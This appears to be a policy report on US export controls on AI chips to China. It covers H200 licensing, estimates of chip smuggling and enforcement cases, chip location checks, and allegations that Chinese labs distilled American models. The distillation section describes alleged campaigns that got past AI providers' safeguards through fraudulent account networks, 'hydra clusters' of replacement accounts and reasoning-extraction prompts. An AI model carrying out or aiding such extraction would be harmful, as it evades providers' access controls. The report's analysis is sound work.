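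Even the smaller figures matter for training. A delivery of 10,000 H200s has more total arithmetic speed than the 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips that DePue estimates DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Kessler's word "trivial" fairly described Nvidia's sales in July, but by autumn several Chinese companies had each received enough H200s to train a model of that size. If the reported number is right, the Hong Kong stockpile would add far more, with about four times the total arithmetic speed of the roughly one million H20s that Nvidia sold to China in 2024.

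Chinese companies were also buying chips that needed no such approval. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful Nvidia product. Their combined list price was over $35 billion, nearly fifteen times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales for the quarter.

### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's import limits would be enough to explain the halt, since Nvidia had little reason to send more chips to a full warehouse. American politics may also have contributed. The announcement came a day after BIS issued new chip rules, and Nvidia set up a board committee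 on national security and export controls the same day, Technopolis News reported.

Huang had left the company the week before amid allegations of extramarital affairs, one with a businesswoman alleged to be a Chinese spy. In remarks prepared for Congress, he denied having believed she was a spy and said, "I do not believe that I ever provided sensitive or confidential information", as quoted in *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). Nvidia's board reinstated him after 11 days, citing input from senior levels of the American government. The Star's *Jensen Huang's return steadies Nvidia* (2026) reported on 28 November that neither the Chinese curbs nor the American scrutiny showed any sign of easing.

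### Pressure on BIS

The trade talks also affected which companies BIS restricted. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained at the July hearing that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese company to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. He accused Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip". Kessler replied that it was important to enforce the existing list.

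Reuters had reported in June that the department was holding back listings for DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks. Its two sources said the administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Because the standard for adding a company is low, a long pause more likely reflects a political decision than a lack of evidence.

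In August 2025 Reuters also reported that thousands of export applications, for many countries, were stuck because of turmoil within BIS. Its sources blamed Kessler's management, which the Commerce Department defended. These accounts come from unnamed people and do not show that anyone ordered staff to approve a particular H200 sale. But a case-by-case rule leaves the decision to officials' judgement, so it offers less protection against such pressure than a presumption of denial.

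Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) described Senate Democrats pressing Trump over the controls when Xi visited in September 2026. Democrats will soon have more power to investigate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won both chambers in November and that incoming committee chairs have promised oversight of Nvidia and chip exports.

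### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Some lawmakers wanted to stop a president from trading away the controls. In December 2025, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which was modeled on the way Congress reviews arms sales. The administration would have to notify Congress before licensing advanced chips for China, and Congress would have 30 days to review the sale and could vote to block it. The committee approved the bill by a large bipartisan majority in January 2026, a week after the H200 rule took effect. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, opposed the bill as an intrusion on the president's authority.

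The version that lawmakers agreed to attach to the annual defence bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval it needed on 3 December. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that the bill had been in preparation for months, but that anger at Huang and questions about Nvidia's compliance with export law helped advance it.

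BIS already presumed it would deny licenses for Blackwell sales to China, so the ban would change little at first. It would mainly take the decision out of trade talks. In August 2025 Trump had said Nvidia might be allowed to sell China a weakened Blackwell, and under existing law BIS could permit that without a vote in Congress. The H200 falls below the Blackwell class, so Nvidia could still apply to sell it under the January 2026 rule, and the chips in Hong Kong would still need Beijing's permission.

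## 2024 to 2026: how many chips are smuggled, and what enforcement has done

Chinese buyers who could not get a licensed chip, or did not want to wait for one, could turn to smugglers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used to play this trade down. He said that companies that bought from Nvidia knew diversion was not allowed and "monitor themselves very carefully", Nellis reported. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Nvidia and its critics now agree that smuggling happens but still disagree about what the company knew, and nobody has a reliable count of the smuggled chips.

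### From the seller to the Chinese buyer

According to prosecutors and journalists, diversion usually starts with an order that looks lawful. A company outside China buys servers in its own name and declares that they are going to a data centre in a country such as Malaysia. Brokers then send the servers on to Hong Kong or the mainland, where dealers resell them. Selling the chips inside China does not break Chinese law, so dealers there can advertise them.

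Journalists have reported extensively on the Chinese end of the trade. In mid-2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. One seller described a single order of 2,000 chips. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, while the H20 was also banned. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which draws on this reporting, notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

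### Estimating the total from known cases

Epoch AI starts its estimate of chip smuggling with twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025. The smallest involved six chips and the largest about 80,000. Together they come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what China is thought to have imported legally or made domestically in the same period. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of that total. As of April 2026, most of the allegations had not been proven in court, though one case, involving 1,776 H100s, is supported by a plea deal.

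Epoch AI then discounts the list, assuming that about 80% of the reporting is accurate and allowing for chips that left their declared route but never reached China. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, while its range for Megaspeed starts at zero.

Epoch AI then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators and journalists have detected between 10% and 80% of the trade, with a middle value of 25%, though a note to the same estimate puts the upper end at 60%. No direct evidence exists for this rate, so Epoch AI drew on research into tax evasion, where the authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%. It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching repeat offenders can also expose their earlier shipments.

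The method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. At a detection rate of 25%, this implies that about 132,000 of the alleged 282,000 really reached China, since 132,000 divided by 0.25 is about 530,000. Keeping the 132,000 fixed and changing only the detection rate gives:

| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,320,000 |
| 25% | 530,000 |
| 80% | 165,000 |

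The total varies eightfold across the rows, although the evidence is the same in each. A rate borrowed from tax evasion may also fit badly here, because two very large schemes dominate the known cases. If schemes of that size are hard to hide, investigators may have found nearly all of them, and the undiscovered cases would be mostly small. But a single undiscovered scheme as large as the alleged Supermicro one would add far more to the total than all the small known cases combined.

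### Estimating it from the number of sellers

Epoch AI's second method multiplies the number of sellers inside China by the number of chips each sells. Most of its ranges come from an earlier estimate by Grunewald and Fist of CNAS. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The middle of those ranges is about 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the estimate to about 146,000.

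Multiplying the low ends of the two ranges gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. Across 2024 and 2025, the method's median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combined the methods by averaging random draws from each range, giving more weight to the known cases because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000, closer to the seller-based figure despite the weighting, because occasional very large draws pull the averages up. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, which is narrower than either method's own interval. The narrowing is justified only if the two methods err independently, but five of the twelve cases are evidence for both, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

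Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the total exceeds 300,000. The evidence from known cases alone doesn't justify that confidence, because Epoch's 90% interval based on it starts at 180,000.

Grunewald and Fist had estimated about 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024, with a 90% interval from 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, extended their estimate to 2025. Epoch AI's comparison, which uses slightly recalculated figures, looks like this:

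| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | CNAS figure | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | none | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 | CNAS figure | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | none | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100-equivalents, both years | none | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's total is almost 50% larger than ChinaTalk's. About half of the difference comes from counting more chips, and the rest from assuming that more of them were newer models. Epoch AI estimates that Blackwells made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025, and each B200 counts as more than two H100s. The three estimates are close, but this is weak evidence that they are right because they all depend on CNAS's assumptions about sellers.

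Even the low end of the range, 290,000, has about fifty times the computing power of the 2,500 Blackwell chips that DePue estimates DeepSeek may have used to train V4-Pro. Smuggling on that scale could supply several laboratories, if they could gather enough chips in one place. But many of the orders journalists found were for dozens or hundreds of chips, which are more useful for running models or small experiments than for training large models.

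### What trade records add

C4ADS, a Washington group that investigates illicit trade through public records, searched official documents for the chips. Its report *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, roughly 0.5% of the sum in the Supermicro indictment. The search counted only chips that the records named explicitly, so these figures are a very low minimum.

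C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, which draws on Chinese procurement contracts, reports that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. A state institute under the industry ministry ordered four A100s. Many of the chips were part of large orders for other equipment, and the sellers were often regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. The contracts are good evidence of who wants the chips, but they don't reliably show when the chips entered China. Companies could import A100s freely until 2022 and A800s until late 2023, so some of these purchases may have come from old stock.

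*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, uses national trade totals and the firm's own data to estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At the average power use of the world's AI chips in January 2026, that would be roughly two million H100-equivalents, more than the top of Epoch AI's range. The comparison is rough, partly because Epoch AI's count stops at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis keeps much of its data for paying subscribers.

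The public part of their evidence is a mismatch between customs records. The value of servers that China records as coming from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan records as going to China. Chinese officials record the country where the goods were made, while Taiwanese officials record where each shipment is going. If a server travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, China records it as coming from Taiwan, but Taiwan records it as an export to Malaysia. The ratio could therefore be enormous without any smuggling, as long as few servers go to China directly. The customs category also includes ordinary servers that need no licence.

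Prices are better evidence. Nanos and colleagues calculate that servers arriving in China through Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for ordinary servers. They consider at least $11 billion of trade in 2026 suspicious. At $400,000 a server and eight chips in each, that would be about 220,000 chips. They believe even more chips reach China from the United States.

Customs data do not show which chip is inside a server, who will use it or whether the seller had a licence. Chinese companies ordered millions of Nvidia's RTX Pro cards in 2026 without needing the approval that an H200 requires. A licensed H200 made in Taiwan could also appear in Chinese records as Taiwanese, and smugglers can declare a server as something else. The prices make large-scale diversion likely, but they are not enough to distinguish it reliably from lawful trade.

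### The Supermicro indictment

By March 2026 the Justice Department had indicted several employees of Supermicro, the American server maker, and arrested an executive. Prosecutors accuse them of sending $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to an intermediary that the indictment calls Company-1. According to the indictment, it "did not have the capacity to store or use" so many servers, and brokers who worked closely with the defendants diverted most of them to China.

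The $2.5 billion is the value of what Company-1 allegedly received. The only amount the indictment explicitly places in China is $510 million of servers, sent in April and May 2025. Epoch AI converts the full sum into about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. With the same mix of chips, $510 million would be about 29,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment's word "most" supports a number well above 29,000, but it doesn't establish the full 141,000.

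BIS had stopped Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 long before the public learned of the case, so investigators may know of other large schemes that no public estimate includes.

On 23 March Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to pause all active licences for advanced Nvidia chips going to China and Southeast Asia. They wrote that BIS could no longer rely on "assurances from executives who have a financial stake in the outcome", according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Export Licenses Must Be Paused, Senators Tell Lutnick* (2026). In the letter, which the Senate Banking Committee published, they argued that a company whose chips were allegedly being diverted on the way to Southeast Asia could hardly control their use in China. Their argument casts doubt on the H200 policy, which depends on exporters' certificates and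 buyers' promises.

### Megaspeed and the missing chips

Megaspeed is a cloud computing company in Singapore. Bloomberg and the *New York Times* have described it as the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports, according to Kondi. Press reports cited by Epoch AI put those imports at 136,000 chips or more by November 2025. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

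Megaspeed's case is the second-largest on Epoch AI's list, with a gap of some 50,000 chips, mostly Blackwells, between import records and Nvidia's inventory count. The gap doesn't show where the chips went, and some might have been in storage or at a site that Nvidia did not count. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reported that Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable American and local laws. Kondi found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

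A joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) gives the official account of the investigation. Commerce opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

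*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a more complicated account that the *New York Times* published in November 2026. In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel emailed the agents investigating Megaspeed to say that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given the company permission to contact them about the case. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to handle the case strictly by the book, according to a Commerce official. Some officials still feared that the contact could taint the case. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its work. This sequence does not prove that Nvidia's email caused the pause, since prosecutors often take over an inquiry when it becomes criminal.

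Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). As of 1 December 2026, no charges in the case were public.

Huang was out of his job for 11 days because of the case. He had admitted a relationship with the former Megaspeed executive whom BIS interviewed in 2025, which created a possible conflict of interest because Nvidia supplied her company. American officials believe she worked for Chinese intelligence, according to Stanciuc (2026), while China calls the spying claims smears. Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation on 8 November, and Huang resigned four days later (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*). The board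 voted unanimously on 23 November to reinstate him, saying it was confident he posed no national security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*).

Hours later BIS announced it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips but did not say that any diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) noted. Unlike Nvidia's "no sell" decision, the listing binds every supplier, and it carries a presumption that license applications will be denied. But it came 17 months after Nvidia's decision, and BIS had already inspected Megaspeed by then.

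In his prepared Senate testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), Huang said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting or would divert" them to China, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. If true, this would clear him of knowingly supplying smugglers, but it leaves open whether Nvidia should have become suspicious sooner. What the company's staff saw before June 2025 could matter more than what Huang believed, because awareness of a high probability of diversion also counts as knowledge. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

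The Commerce Department's conduct is also in dispute. Unnamed insiders told CBS News that Lutnick and his deputies had impeded smuggling investigations, and that department investigators had turned to the FBI (*Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, 2026). A department spokesperson, responding to the earlier *Times* report, had said the department was "aggressively enforcing its rules". The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear on 17 December.

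### Prosecutions, penalties and staff

Defending their record in the joint statement, the two departments say that prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged 17 defendants in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips. They also say that penalties in export control cases are 18 times as high as under President Biden. That figure covers all export control cases, so it would include ones such as Cadence's, which concerned design tools.

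On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had shut down a ring that exported at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to a letter published by the Office of Rep. Amo. The department called the chips "the building blocks of AI superiority". President Trump announced the H200 sales to China the same day. The two decisions are legally consistent, since a licensed buyer accepts conditions that a smuggler avoids, but the president's approval makes it harder to argue in court that the chip threatens national security.

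Penalties deter smugglers only if the risk of getting caught is high enough. Suppose a smuggler buys $100 million of servers and can resell them for $150 million, with a one in four chance of getting caught. A penalty of $150 million would cancel the expected profit, because a three in four chance of gaining $50 million balances a one in four chance of losing $150 million. The law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction, which would be enough here. But a front company may have no assets left by the time it receives a fine, and its owners may live where American courts cannot reach them.

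BIS needs investigators to catch more smugglers, but it has been losing staff. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reported turnover of nearly 20%. Reuters reported that posts for export control officers in China were vacant and that the acting head of the enforcement office had retired. Warren complained in a July 2026 letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), that the average licence application took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. Slow licensing mainly hurts lawful exporters. Smugglers benefited more from the long pause in Entity List additions, which had numbered 465 in 2023, because they could keep buying through companies that officials already suspected.

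### Checking where a chip is

An inspector can visit only a few data centres a year, and a buyer can move servers after the visit. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that exported advanced chips have a way of verifying their location. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved to an undeclared place or that someone had tampered with it. Negotiators added the bill, along with other chip bills, to the annual defence bill in December 2026.

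One method of checking a chip's location uses the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. The server measures the delay and checks the signature, which proves that this particular chip replied. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 6 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 1,800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 900 kilometres away.

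Suppose a server in Singapore contacts a chip that should be just across the border, in the Malaysian state of Johor. If the chip replies within 6 milliseconds, it cannot be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. Even at the speed of light, a signal would need more than 17 milliseconds for that round trip.

A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location, because network congestion can delay the reply from a chip that has not been smuggled. A smuggler cannot make a distant chip's reply arrive early, but could extract the chip's secret key and put it in a device near the server. The method therefore needs well-protected keys, and servers within a few hundred kilometres of each data centre. A chip that its owner keeps offline will not reply, but BIS would know which chips had not replied and could send its few inspectors to look for them. In the Megaspeed case, such a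 system could have shown which of the 50,000 missing chips were still in Malaysia.

Nvidia objected in August 2025 to putting backdoors or "kill switches" in its chips, arguing that hackers would find and exploit them. This is a strong argument against a remote off switch, which an attacker could use to shut down legitimate users' computers, such as a hospital's. It applies less to a timing check, which only needs the chip to answer a message, although any extra function gives attackers something more to probe. Nvidia could also lose sales, because foreign customers may not want chips that send data to the US government. Chinese officials had questioned the company about backdoors in the H20 only days before it objected.

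Huang has since told the Senate that Nvidia had deployed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, and that no company could stop smuggling alone. If customers can choose whether to run the tool, smugglers will leave it off, so a legal requirement would still help. Neither a voluntary nor a mandatory tool would detect a Chinese company renting chips abroad, because those chips are where their owner declared them to be.

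## 2025 to 2026: the dispute over distilling American models

Distillation lets a Chinese developer benefit from advanced American chips without buying, smuggling or renting any. An American company runs its model on those chips and sells the answers, which the developer uses to train a weaker model of its own. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this soon after R1 appeared in January 2025, and in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of it. Large laboratories, including those that object to the practice, also routinely use distillation internally, so the dispute is mostly about whose models a developer may learn from and how it gets access to them.

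### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google described the original method in 2015, for image and speech recognition. They trained a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". Before writing each word, a language model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. For the capital of Australia, a teacher might give 95% to Canberra, 4% to Sydney and 1% to Melbourne. An ordinary training text contains only the word "Canberra", but the student in the original method is trained to match all three probabilities, so it also learns which wrong answers are nearly right.

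The student's penalty for each word is −Σ p × log q, summed over the vocabulary, where p is the teacher's probability for a word and q is the student's. The penalty is smallest when p and q are equal for every word. Because the small probabilities carry much of the extra information, developers often enlarge them first. They commonly take the square root of each probability and rescale the results to add up to 100%, which turns 95%, 4% and 1% into about 76%, 16% and 8%.

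Hinton and colleagues measured how much it helps to train a model on a teacher model's probabilities. A speech model trained on all their recordings classified 58.9% of short stretches of sound correctly. A model trained on only 3% of the recordings reached 44.5% with ordinary labels and 57.0% with the teacher's probabilities.

A customer of a paid AI service usually gets only the written answer. In the formula, p is then 1 for the word the teacher wrote and 0 for all others, so each word teaches the student less. The developer compensates by choosing good examples. It sends the teacher prompts that cover the skill it wants, such as repairing faulty code, and filters out bad replies, for instance by running the code. It then trains the student to predict the rest word by word. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner described this as a way of creating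 synthetic training data. Toner directs a research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.

Distillation projects can be small. In one published Chinese example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 in November 2024, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, according to a Reuters review in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

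A model's answers are more useful for distillation when they include the reasoning. The answer to a maths problem may be a single number, but the steps leading to it can run to thousands of words and show a method that works on other problems. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* calls this step-by-step reasoning the most expensive capability to build. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from customers and showed them a summary, partly to keep competitors from copying it.

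A teacher model can also grade the student's answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training favours the attempts that score well. A computer can score code by running it, but an essay or a business plan needs a judge, and a strong model can do that job. The student then learns from the teacher's scores without being trained on the teacher's own answers.

### Why laboratories distil, and what it saves

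Small models are cheaper to run, so AI companies train them using their largest models. Google makes its fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models this way, according to Toner, and academics often distil commercial models for research. The companies mostly accept this as long as nobody uses the result to compete with them.

A shortage of chips gives a developer another reason to distill. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query. Suppose a student model solves a certain kind of hard problem once in 1,000 attempts. To get one good solution from it, the developer has to generate and check about 1,000 long attempts. A teacher model that usually solves such problems needs only one or two attempts, which run on the American company's chips.

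Export controls on hardware do not cover distillation, because it does not involve shipping chips. They still limit what a distiller can do with the American model's answers, because it needs its own chips to train a new model on them and to serve customers. Distillation therefore weakens the controls most by reducing the computing power a laboratory would otherwise spend on trial and error.

### What the American companies allege

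Microsoft's security researchers were the first to raise the alarm. In 2024, according to Just Security, they saw people allegedly connected with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid service. After DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

OpenAI told the House Select Committee on the CCP that DeepSeek employees had got round OpenAI's safeguards to "extract reasoning outputs", and that R1's reasoning and phrasing resembled those of OpenAI's own models. The committee used this account in *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a bipartisan report of April 2025, and concluded that unauthorised distillation by DeepSeek was "highly likely". Others have since stated this as fact, including Mahmood, who testified to the committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek had used a distillation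 attack "to create its model R1".

OpenAI sent the committee a second memo on 12 February 2026. The company accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories and said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences, as Bloomberg reported in the Taipei Times (2026). Most of the hostile distillation that OpenAI saw appeared to come from China, with some from Russia.

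Eleven days later, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published the most detailed accusation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China. It did not divide the accounts by company, apart from putting Moonshot's in the hundreds, but it did divide the exchanges:

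| | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | How Anthropic identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, inoffensive answers on censored topics | synchronised accounts with shared payment methods; request data traced to individual researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | coding, tool use, operating a computer, vision | request data that matched public profiles of senior staff |
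| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and tool use by AI agents | request data, infrastructure, timing that fitted its public product plans |

DeepSeek, the company at the centre of the political argument, accounts for less than 1% of the total, but its alleged prompts were unusual. Some gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out reasoning that could have led to it, which would produce the kind of worked steps companies try to hide. Others used Claude as a grader.

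The MiniMax case is the strongest of the three because Anthropic observed it as it happened. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch to new models, but they rarely do so across so many accounts at once, with prompts aimed at the same few skills.

Google reported a sharp rise in attempts to distil its Gemini models, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract Gemini's reasoning. Google did not limit the accusation to China.

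Chinese users reach these services through resellers. Some run what Anthropic calls "hydra clusters", networks of accounts in which a new account replaces each banned one. One network allegedly ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The committee describes a large open market built on free software that passes requests from one service to another. It says that a wholesaler called Chatfire handles over $1 million of model use a day, and that another reseller, CloseAI, advertises "model distillation training" as a reason to buy.

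Most of that market probably has little to do with distillation. People in China cannot buy Claude directly, and many want it for the same reasons as people elsewhere. But a reseller can read every prompt and reply that passes through its computers, so it could save them and sell them as training data. A laboratory that bought them could distil Claude without sending it any prompts itself.

### What outsiders can and cannot check

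Nobody outside the American companies can verify the central evidence, which consists of network addresses, payment records and customers' requests. Publishing it would expose private data and show distillers how they were detected. Anthropic says that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their services, but those companies also compete with the accused. Anthropic supports export controls and argues in the same document that distillation makes them more necessary. Its interest is a reason for caution, though the three cases differ enough in scale and detail that they do not read like a standard complaint.

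The counts depend on judgement too. The resellers mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, so Anthropic had to decide which exchanges belonged to a campaign. An AI company also can't see what a customer does with its replies, and some of the 16 million exchanges may have been used for tests or discarded instead of being used for training.

In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek wrote that it had not deliberately trained R1's base model on text from OpenAI's models, but that some of the web pages it collected contained such text. That would explain a similar style even if DeepSeek had extracted nothing from OpenAI's models, but it doesn't address OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek employees got round its safeguards.

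The published method also shows that DeepSeek could have got much of R1's ability without OpenAI. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, using reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples of reasoning. The model's score on the AIME, a competition for strong American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Other researchers have since reproduced the method on smaller models. So even if DeepSeek did take some answers from American models, R1 is weak evidence that Chinese laboratories need such answers to build models that reason.

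Outsiders can check the scientific literature. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and official documents. In one, from April 2025, Alibaba's researchers wrote that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. An earlier Reuters review, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found similar work by military researchers in more than 80 papers and patents. These documents show that distillation of American models is common in China and that the researchers saw no need to hide it. But they mostly describe small or specialised models and cannot confirm the alleged secret campaigns to distil American models for the leading ones.

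### What imitation transfers

The first well-known experiments in imitating chatbots suggested that the method was weak. For the 2023 paper *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained small models on up to 150 million words or parts of words from ChatGPT's answers. Human judges rated most of the models' replies as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and coding, the models improved little or not at all unless the copied answers covered the same kind of task. They had learned to sound confident and well organised. Starting from a better base model helped much more than training on more answers.

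That result predates models that write out their reasoning. DeepSeek's R1 paper, from January 2025, contains a cleaner comparison. DeepSeek trained two versions of the same base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. One scored 47.0% on the AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The other scored 72.6% after training on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had produced with its own models, most of them worked reasoning from R1. For a model of that size, training on a stronger model's reasoning cost less and worked much better than reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek added that going beyond the best existing models would still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

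A few weeks later, in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues used far fewer examples. They collected 1,000 difficult questions, with reasoning generated by one of Google's Gemini models, and trained another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. The training raised the model's score on 30 AIME problems from 8 to 15. It took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours.

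Seven chip-hours is too little training to teach a model mathematics. Alibaba had already trained Qwen on trillions of words, and the 1,000 examples mainly taught the model to use what it had already learned at greater length and more carefully. This result fits the 2023 findings better than it first seems to, because imitation works well for a skill that the student model nearly has and poorly for knowledge that it lacks. A year later, DeepSeek's V3.2 showed the same pattern, with reasoning close to GPT-5's but narrower knowledge of the world, although reinforcement learning could also have produced that pattern.

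The 2025 experiments mostly measured mathematics, where a short answer is right or wrong, but Anthropic says its attackers were after coding and multi-step tool use. In those tasks, a student model must recover from its own mistakes as well as repeat a teacher's successful run. Reuters reported that researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to train a smaller model to coordinate several AI agents. So some of this ability transfers from teacher to student, but how much is unclear.

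### Sixteen million exchanges compared with a training set

Anthropic did not publish the length of the exchanges. If Claude's average reply was 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the three campaigns collected about 33 billion tokens, or one-thousandth of the 33 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V4-Pro. DeepSeek's own 150,000 exchanges would equal about one part in 110,000 of that training set. Even if the replies were ten times as long, the three campaigns' total would equal only 1% of it. The exchanges could not have replaced the main stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its knowledge.

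The comparison is very different for the final stage of training. DeepSeek needed about 800,000 examples to turn Qwen into a good reasoner, and Muennighoff and colleagues needed 1,000. MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges are about sixteen times DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. The 150,000 exchanges allegedly made by DeepSeek would be plenty to teach a particular skill.

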